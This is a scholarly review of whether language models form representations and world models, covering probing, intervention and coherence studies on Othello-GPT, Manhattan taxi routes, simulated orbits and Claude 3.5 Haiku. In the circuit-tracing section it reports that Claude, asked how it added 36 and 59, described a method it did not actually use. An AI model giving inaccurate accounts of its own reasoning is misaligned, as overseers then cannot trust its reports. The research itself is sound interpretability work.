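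The method answers the objection about dimensions because it compares only distances. But it relies on knowing which input produced each activation. Laakso and Cottrell could compare the distance between "red" and "blue" in two networks because they had shown both networks the same red and blue samples. Without a record of which sample produced which activation, they would have faced the same difficulty that arises with the board. So the measure shows that two networks arrange the same things similarly, but shared causes determine which things those are.

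### Replacing reference with usefulness

Pesonen proposes to explain mental content the way some philosophers of science explain scientific models, instead of by reference and truth. On Pesonen's account, a model represents something for a user and a purpose, by letting the user draw inferences that are good enough for that purpose. Someone could use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda lie relative to one another, but it would be pointless to ask whether the pepper mill really represents Kaunas outside that conversation. Physicists developed the Ising model to study magnets, and social scientists now use it to study how opinions spread, so its structure does not determine what it is a model of.

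Scientists can stipulate what their models stand for, but nobody inside the head can do this for a mental model. Pesonen replaces stipulation with goal-directed activity. An agent that learns by trial and reward builds a model while dealing with a situation, and the model represents the aspects of that situation that matter to the task. This resembles Shea's appeal to success, except that Pesonen does not require a model to share its target's structure in order to represent it. He grants that a model would hardly ever support good inferences if it captured nothing about its target.

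The proposal explains why a simplified or distorted model can be useful, but it has trouble with false beliefs that serve a purpose well. A hiker who falsely believes that every mushroom in a wood is poisonous will avoid being poisoned by them. Pesonen holds that only some purposes require accuracy, but Fodor's realism about beliefs requires that the hiker's belief be false whatever the hiker's purposes. Defining a representation as something that can be correct or incorrect also seems to require more than usefulness.

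### Colour, direction and geography in language models

Researchers have found several structural correspondences between language models and the world. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues studied colour terms in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They gave the models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive, and recorded the activations. They compared distances among the activations with distances in CIELAB, a three-dimensional system that places colours according to how similar they look to people. Williams describes the correspondences they found as modest but statistically significant.

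Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3 in 2022 using only its answers. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the experiment, they showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few sample answers giving the direction of the 1. After seeing examples of only northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could also label southerly and westerly ones. After seeing numerical codes for shades of red with their names, it could also name blues. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the grids so that the usual words no longer matched the usual directions, and GPT-3 quickly adapted to the new examples. This makes it less likely that GPT-3 had memorised the answers. It also illustrates the problem of the board, because the same pattern of directions fitted the grid in several orientations and GPT-3 needed a few examples to tell which one applied.

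Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps and timelines inside existing models, including the Llama-2 family. They gave the models the names of places and events, then trained linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, to predict coordinates and dates from the activations. In the largest Llama-2 model, with seventy billion weights, the coordinates predicted for places the probes had not been trained on formed a recognisable map of the world. The same directions in activation space predicted location for both cities and landmarks, and some individual units tracked position or time.

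None of these results by itself shows that a model exploits a match with colours or places. Williams's competing explanation is that the ways people use "turquoise" and "navy" may have a structure that matches the structure of colours. A language model might then succeed because its activations match those patterns of use, and match the colours only as a side effect. Intervening on one activation would not decide between these explanations, or even show sensitivity to structure, because the relations among activations are supposed to correspond to something.

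An experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues comes closer to testing sensitivity to a relation. They found that when a language model answered "Warsaw" to a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to the activation. When they added this vector in other contexts, the model could say "Beijing" where it would otherwise have said "China", and "Mogadishu" instead of "Somalia". Often the added vector only raised the ranking of the right city, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Williams takes this as tentative evidence that processing in some models depends on how activations are placed relative to one another. This leaves open whether the relation concerns capitals or the words for them.

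Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested spatial relations more systematically, in a Llama-3.2 model with three billion weights. They wrote short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes could recover the relation from the model's activations almost perfectly. If the model had an inner space like physical space, the directions for "left" and "right" should be opposites, and the direction for "above and left" should be the sum of the directions for "above" and "left". In one late layer, "left" was within about 15 degrees of the exact opposite of "right", but "in front" was 84 degrees from the opposite of "behind". For combined relations, the sum differed from the actual direction by an average of 67 degrees.

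The fit became much better when Tehenan and colleagues kept only the few dimensions along which the activations varied most, with the average gap for combined directions falling to 6 degrees. A good fit is easier to get with few dimensions, and a phrase such as "above and left" contains the words for its parts, so shared wording may explain some of the result. The result still suggests that only a small part of each activation has roughly the structure of space. Tehenan and colleagues also report that changing this part shifts the model's answers, which is the kind of evidence needed to show exploitation.

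### Do large models converge on one representation of reality?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the much stronger claim that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare the images and texts that networks learn from to the shadows in Plato's cave. They argue that fewer arrangements of inner states will work as the number of tasks grows, that larger networks are better at finding the best arrangement, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

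To measure convergence between a vision model A and a language model B, they used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. For each pair i, they found the ten nearest images according to A and the ten nearest captions according to B, and counted how many of the same pairs appeared in both sets. If N(i) is the set of k nearest neighbours and n is the number of pairs, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

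Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same, compared with about one in a hundred by chance.

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world in which each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. Two images then occur close together exactly as often as the two corresponding sentences do. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, such a network makes the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to

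log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. These probabilities are the same for images and sentences, so a network trained on either would learn the same similarities. Colours provide some support, since Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same layout of colours from pixels that occur together in photographs as from words that occur together in text. But real images and captions do not correspond one to one. As they acknowledge, no image shows what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means.

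*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. Huh and colleagues could avoid this objection by saying that networks converge on similarities that these statistics determine, which is all their proof requires.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can seem more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures give higher scores to unrelated activations when the activations contain more numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched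 their images, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which things are near each other, but not in the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

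Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with up to fifteen million images, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have few other cars near it, so its neighbours are the same in both models. In a large collection, the nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model may be captions about the same make. The score held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models do share broad categories.

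Neither correction is final. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Gröger and colleagues' result may depend on correcting the best match among layers. The overall trend kept its direction when the layers were fixed, so they regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. They also attribute at least part of the drop in large collections to the fact that an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it there. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models, some newer than those Huh and colleagues used. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours was 0.66 with detailed human captions, but only 0.46 with Wikipedia's short and noisy ones. Scores between vision and language models rose above 0.3 on the detailed captions, while two models of the same kind reached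 about 0.5. These studies support partial agreement between vision and language models that grows with ability on some tests, but they do not establish a single endpoint.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even complete agreement would not show that the models represent reality, because it would leave the disjunction problem unsolved. Suppose a photograph shows a horse in poor light, and the caption writer mistook it for a dog. A vision model and a language model may both place this pair among the dogs. Their neighbours then match, and because shared mistakes do not lower the score, it is the same whether the models' states mean "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light".

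Landau and Keren add that Gröger and colleagues' findings show this problem arising in practice. That seems wrong, since those findings concern chance similarity between two networks, not the choice between two contents for one state. But their main point holds for every measure of this kind, because researchers supply the pairs of images and captions and the measure compares only the arrangement. Landau and Keren recommend studying how a state contributes to success at a particular task and how later parts of the network use it. That calls for experiments inside a single network, where researchers can change a state and observe the effect on the output.

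## Do the inner states of language models drive what they do?

A state inside a network could match something in the world without affecting the network's output. Goldstein and Levinstein adopt Fodor's condition that a representation must have causal powers, and they argue that language models meet it. In Fodor's own work, this is one of several requirements on beliefs and desires. If an activation represents something, changing the activation should change what the model writes in a way that fits what it supposedly represents. For example, erasing the information that a subject is plural makes a model produce the wrong verb form.

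Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT, a network that receives only lists of moves in the board game Othello, to explain how a successful probe could mislead researchers about whether a model's inner states drive what it does. If the network's activations contain only a record of the moves, a probe trained to report the board could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from the moves, even though the network never did. Or the network might track the board in one part of an activation, while the probe reads it from another part that the network doesn't use.

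### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built Othello-GPT to test whether a network that learns only to continue sequences forms a model of what produces them. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, and a disc may have changed colour several times since a player placed it.

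The network has eight layers, and each activation consists of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has sixty words, one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. The input doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours, or even that there is a board. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from human championships, of which they had about 140,000.

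After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The copy trained on championship games made illegal predictions about 5 per cent of the time. To check whether the network had just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move. There are four opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

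Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong in every layer. Two-layer probes, which can compute more complicated functions, got only 1.7 per cent wrong in the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2 per cent on a network with random weights. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

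The random network helps test whether the probes calculated the board from the moves instead of finding it already represented in the network. Its activations still contain information about the moves, so a probe that could do this calculation should have done well there too. That the probes did not do well is decent but not conclusive evidence against this explanation, because the trained network might just encode the moves in a form that is easier to calculate from.

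### Changing one square

Li and colleagues edited the information to test whether the network used it. They calculated which changes to the activation at the latest move would change the probe's output for one chosen square to a different colour, then made those changes. Later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth through the last.

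A simple position shows what should happen. Suppose Black opens on f5, which traps the white disc on e5 and turns it black, leaving White with only the disc on d4. If an edit turns e5 white again, White's legal moves change as follows.

| White's move | Actual board | Board with e5 white |
|---|---|---|
| d6 | legal | legal |
| f4 | legal | legal |
| f6 | legal | illegal |
| c5 | illegal | legal |
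| e3 | illegal | legal |
| g5 | illegal | legal |

If the network uses the edited state, f6 should drop out of its predictions and c5, e3 and g5 should come in. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of this kind on boards that could occur in a game. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N highest predictions and counted the moves it wrongly included plus the legal moves it missed. They found an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they scored the network's original predictions against the edited boards.

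No game could produce the edited board in the example, because the first move always leaves four black discs and one white. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal play could reach, and the edits worked at least as well, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. These boards matter because an edit towards a reachable board might just give the network the activation that some other game would have produced, and the network could then continue that game without using the board. This can't happen with an unreachable board, because no game leads to it.

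### Mine and yours

Because the linear probes had failed, the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation in the same network. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. These probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes for black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures for the same coding.

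This coding suits the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once discs are labelled "mine" or "yours". It also explains why linear probes did badly on colours. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's, so to identify a disc's colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is in a way that no weighted sum can. The two-layer probes could do this, so they probably did a small part of the computation themselves.

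That concern is much weaker for the linear probes. Who owns a disc depends on a whole sequence of captures, which no weighted sum over a list of moves could reliably work out. A linear probe on the network's first layer already gets 90.9 per cent of squares right, so much of the accuracy requires only one layer of processing. But the rise from there to 99.6 per cent comes from the network's later layers, not from the probe.

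Nanda and colleagues also made simpler edits. To change the owner of a disc, they took the direction for "mine" or "yours" on that square, which is a fixed list of numbers, and added it to the activation in each layer. This left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc and left 0.02 errors per board. Since one direction per square works across many board positions, it is a plausible vehicle for a content such as "the disc on e5 is mine".

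The board does not explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and later research suggests that the network relies on many separate rules. But edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of making its predictions.

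### Tracing steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Othello-GPT is tiny and learned only Othello. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It is harder to know what to look for in such a model, and a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces part of the model with a substitute that imitates it using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. They then trace which features promote which others on the way to an answer. The trace describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Researchers test it by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself.

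Claude completes an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

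In another experiment, the first line of a rhyming couplet ended with "grab it", and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, and suppressing them changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

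They also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude produced a synonym in the right language each time.

The researchers could not have learned how Claude reached its answers just by asking it. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

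Goldstein and Levinstein use these results to argue that representations in language models have individual effects and also form chains of reasoning. The results support this for the cases studied, but it is unclear how far they generalize. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. The substitute imitates Claude imperfectly, and it takes as given how Claude moves information from one word to another. Some edits also had to be unnaturally strong, with the "synonym" features needing six times their normal activation. Such an edit shows what effect a state can have, but the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

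Goldstein and Levinstein also mention "activation oracles", a method from 2026 in which researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They think such methods partly remove the worry that a probe has found something the model never uses, since researchers don't train them to detect one chosen feature. This seems doubtful for oracles, because an oracle is itself a language model and so is much more capable than a small probe of working out an answer that the original model never computed. Researchers would still need to check its answers by intervening.

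### Harding's and Yetman's conditions

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a stricter usage, in which a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding presents these criteria as testable conditions that many theories of representation share, rather than as a complete theory.

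Harding uses the example of BERT, an early language model, classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT has a state that represents a word's part of speech and can be wrong.

One activation can carry several contents, so an edit aimed at one property might change the output by disturbing another. As a control, Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give the same results after the edit as before. For example, an edit that changes the represented owner of square e5 should not change the probe results for other squares.

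Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient, though perhaps not necessary, for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, and the system can use that information. Using it enables behaviour that relates to the feature and holds up when circumstances change slightly. Finally, the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

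Yetman argues that language models have such states by rejecting the main alternative, that a model is a huge look-up table of memorised inputs and outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, whereas Othello-GPT could handle games with an opening it had never seen. But Yetman does not think that behaviour alone settles the matter. A driver who reaches her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map, or just a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. Finding out requires looking inside, and Yetman regards the edits by Nanda and colleagues as showing that Othello-GPT meets all four conditions. An edit with no effect would be harder to interpret, since the network might have a second mechanism that produces the same output.

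A sceptic could reply that language models retrieve similar cases instead of exact ones. A translation program that has stored French words for "cat" and "kitten" might translate "kitty" by comparing pairs of letters. Yetman answers that the stored letter patterns would themselves be representations of the input. This answer protects the conclusion that language models have representations but weakens it, because many people who think language models only match patterns could accept it.

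### Could the network be wrong about the board?

Millière and Buckner point out that a state may pass the tests of probing and intervention and still not be a representation. The tension in a bicycle's brake cable carries information about how hard the rider is squeezing the lever. The brakes respond to that tension, and pulling on the cable slows the bicycle. But we can explain all of this without saying that the cable represents anything, correctly or incorrectly.

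Othello-GPT's states are more interesting than the cable because their effects depend on one another. In the example above, turning e5 white makes c5 legal only because d5 holds a black disc. The simplest summary of these effects is that the network computes its predictions as if e5 were white. This is a good reason to say that Othello-GPT has a world model in the working sense, since its success depends on its states matching the board.

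The interventions show that the states cause behaviour, but not that they are about the board or can be true or false. Given Fodor's formality condition, an edit would have the same effects whatever the states meant. Editing SHRDLU's memory would also have changed its plans, although on Fodor's 1994 view its symbols did not mean "block". Goldstein and Levinstein accept that causal powers may not be enough for representation, and argue separately that language models meet other conditions.

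On a rival account, the states track properties of the list of moves rather than the board. Every legal list of moves determines a board, so a state that tracks who owns e5 also tracks some complicated property of the list. Both accounts predict the same moves for ordinary games. The unreachable boards slightly favour the board account, because someone could set out such a position on a table even though no legal list of moves leads to it.

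Finding systematic errors would provide a different kind of evidence, and Millière and Buckner describe how to look for them. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers first check whether a probe classifies the activation for the subject as plural. If it does, they change the activation to singular, leave the other information in it alone, and see whether the model now writes a singular verb. If so, that is evidence that the model got the verb wrong because it had misrepresented the subject.

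The same test could be applied to the copy of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which makes an illegal prediction about one time in twenty. Suppose one of these illegal moves would have been legal if e5 had belonged to the other player, and the probe decodes e5 as that player's. If correcting this one state removes the illegal move, the network had applied the rules correctly to the wrong board. If the correction makes no difference, the mistake probably came from somewhere else, or the probe misread the activation.

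Yetman does not think that representation requires a condition about error. A map of Toronto with accurate highways and inaccurate streets would serve a driver who never leaves the highways, so a representation can be mostly wrong without causing failure. But this example depends on the map being wrong about the streets, so the map meets Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The example does show that researchers cannot infer from a system's success that its representations are accurate.

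Even a positive result would depend on a standard of correctness. Harding bases this standard on the task and counts a state as incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property the input lacks, which usually makes the system perform worse. Millière and Buckner base the standard on the training process that selected the state for a function.

The disjunction problem arises here too. If an unusual run of captures regularly makes the network code e5 as "mine" when the disc belongs to the opponent, we could say that the state is wrong, or that it means "e5 is mine or there has been an unusual run of captures" and is correct. The resulting illegal move is a reason to prefer the first description, because the move would be legal if e5 were mine, but an unusual run of captures would not make it legal. But this reason appeals to the state's effects, and in Fodor's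 theory a state's causes determine its content.

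## Do those states add up to one coherent model?

A state needs more than causal powers to function as a belief. If Mary's belief that there is juice in the refrigerator, together with her desire for juice, regularly made her sneeze, it would have an effect but would not be functioning as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore adopt another of Fodor's conditions on beliefs and desires, that inner states must interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. They apply it to the activations of language models and cite research on world models as evidence that language models meet it.

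### From a model of the board to ordinary reasoning

Goldstein and Levinstein define a world model as a representation of objects, their properties and the causal relations among them. It has to stay consistent across contexts and be abstract enough to cover new cases. One of their examples is Othello-GPT. They concede, however, that the rules of Othello work like a grammar, allowing some moves and excluding others, so tracking those rules may not amount to modelling a physical process.

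Another example is a network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network first memorised its examples, but with more training it learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotation. They also cite an experiment in which Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about makeshift tools, such as a bundle of cloth on a stick, and had it judge whether the tool was a mop. Its judgements, like people's, depended more on the tool's shape and how it was used than on why it was made.

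These results only partly support attributing folk reasoning to the models. Folk psychology includes generalisations about how people infer beliefs from other beliefs, and about how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour. Othello-GPT does something like inference when it goes from the state of the board to the legal moves, but none of its known states plays the role of a desire. The copy trained on random games predicts legal moves without favouring winning ones. The addition network is systematic, but it adds by rotating a circle, which hardly anyone does. The mop experiment comes closest to ordinary reasoning, but it relied only on GPT-4's answers, and Musker and Pavlick avoid concluding that GPT-4 builds causal models.

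Coherence still matters because a belief normally affects every decision it bears on. Someone who believes a bridge is closed will drive another way, warn a visitor and expect traffic elsewhere. If a network's state for the bridge depended on the route taken to it, that state would not behave like a belief in this respect. Incoherence is therefore better evidence that a network lacks folk reasoning than coherence is that it has it.

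### Same state, same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests of coherence for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. The tests draw on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. If the description of the domain has no redundant states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

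A corridor has four rooms, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Someone starts in room 1 and moves left (L) or right (R), but cannot go through the end walls.

| History | Room reached | L next | R next | LL next | RR next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | legal | legal | illegal | legal |
| RRL | 2 | legal | legal | illegal | legal |
| RR | 3 | legal | legal | legal | illegal |

A model with a coherent picture of the corridor should allow the same continuations after R as after RRL, since both lead to room 2. If it allows RR after only one of them, it has in effect split room 2 into two places, which Vafa and colleagues call a failure of compression. The model should also distinguish R from RR, which leads to room 3. No single move can reveal the difference, since both moves are legal in both rooms, but the continuation RR is legal only from room 2. If the model allows RR after both histories,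 it has merged the two rooms, which is a failure of distinction.

Researchers who check only the next move can therefore miss serious faults. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that gives every column the same probability, whatever the position, is wrong only when a column is full. With 1,000 rows, its predictions are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. They prove that a model recovers the domain if it gets the set of legal next steps exactly right after every history, but a model can be nearly perfect at this and still be far from recovering the domain.

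Their tests examine only behaviour, so a program using a look-up table could pass them. Li and colleagues, who used the example of the robot vacuum cleaner to define a world model, think it unhelpful to say that a program with a look-up table for tic-tac-toe has a model of the game, even if the program is perfectly accurate. A good score is therefore evidence of a world model only when combined with evidence from probes and interventions.

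### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The right continuation depends on both the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. Both almost always predicted a legal next turn, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. For new pairs of intersections, the network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97 per cent of the time.

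To measure compression, Vafa and colleagues took two histories that led to the same state and sampled 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The network failed if it gave any step in those continuations a probability of 1 per cent or less after the other history. To measure distinction, they found continuations that were legal from one state but not from another, and counted how many the network also accepted from the first state and rejected from the second. They then tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. They ran the same tests on the two copies of Othello-GPT.

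| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid without detours | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

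A network can have the right map or board and still get a low compression score. Two championship games can reach the same position by different moves, and the order of the moves may indicate how strong the players are, so a good predictor might reasonably expect different replies. But this doesn't explain why the network trained on championship games started to make illegal moves after a few detours. It more likely had learned about the positions that good players reach and little about the others.

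Even the network trained on random routes produced routes that implied an odd street map of Manhattan. When Vafa and colleagues drew this map, some streets headed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. The network's errors were not just random slips, because when the researchers added random errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

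Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried to improve coherence by changing the training objective. They trained networks to predict up to eight steps ahead and penalised predictions that strayed from the network's own later activations. On shortest routes, the compression score rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1 per cent detours rose from 69 to 73 per cent. Training on random routes made a much larger difference. The network trained on random routes was also larger than the one trained on shortest routes, but another network of that larger size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, had a compression score of only 0.05. The coverage of the training data therefore seems to have mattered more than network size. The near-perfect scores on random Othello games also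 show that networks of this kind can learn a coherent model of at least some domains.

Vafa and colleagues also tested some general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. It often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected the same clue after an equivalent set. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

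### Planetary orbits

A network could also have a coherent model of what it predicts without representing what produces it. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling apples and the tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits would learn the force that explains them.

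They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task. Their idea was that a learner with little data has to fall back on whatever structure it already has, so its guesses about new cases reveal that structure. The new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is

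F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not even mention distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses and positions yielded Newton's law every time.

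The force in this test depends on the planet's mass, but the planet's path hardly does, so a network given only the path cannot work out the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths do carry information about both masses, and again got a wrong formula. The missing information about mass therefore probably does not explain the failure.

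They ran a small version of the test on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and all three models are now out of date.

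In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that much of the failure came from how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the map of space it learned was too rough to give accurate distances. They therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise so that small errors would not build up.

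These networks learned different things depending on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. With only two, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues call the first result a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one. The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions, so training a network only to predict orbits does not particularly favor representing forces.

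The evidence for the Newtonian model is weaker than it looks. If positions are recorded at short intervals, the acceleration is roughly proportional to

(next position) − 2 × (current position) + (previous position).

A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two has almost computed the force already. Finding the force with a probe does not show that the network would use it for anything else. Liu and colleagues also gave the networks part of the answer by limiting them to two positions, because they knew that Newtonian motion depends on no more than that.

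Sometimes no learner could find the law from the data. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe an object moving in a circle around a fixed centre. Gravity could produce this motion, but so could a force that grows with distance, as a spring's does, and even an endless and perfect recording would fit both. Releasing the object from rest at twice the distance would distinguish them, because the spring-like force would pull eight times as hard as gravity there. Vafa and colleagues' data did not have this ambiguity, because most of their orbits were ellipses with the sun at a focus, and a spring-like force would put the sun at the centre. But any system that only observes can face this kind of ambiguity, and a language model in training cannot carry out experiments to resolve it.

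The Keplerian networks have a world model in this report's working sense if their predictions depend on the ellipse they encode. They lack the model the researchers were looking for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a model that someone has specified in advance.

### Many rules or one board?

In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager published a forum post arguing that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each apply only in certain situations. One rule might mark e5 as "mine" whenever the opponent has just played f5 and certain discs are in place, while separate rules cover other squares and directions. Vafa and colleagues cite the post as evidence for heuristics instead of a coherent world model. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the heuristics as working alongside a model of the board.

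Goldstein and Levinstein's description fits the interventions better, since edits to the board changed the predicted moves in the right way. Local rules are also compatible with a coherent model. A pocket calculator adds with many small circuits that each respond to only a few digits, and its answers are still consistent. If the network trained on random games works by local rules, they must add up to something close to a consistent board, given the network's compression score of 0.98.

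In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found a more specific weakness. They took networks that could already predict Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, its version often still had the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as they needed for the next move. Training on Othello did help with other questions about the board, though. After a little further training, a network that had learned to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network that had not.

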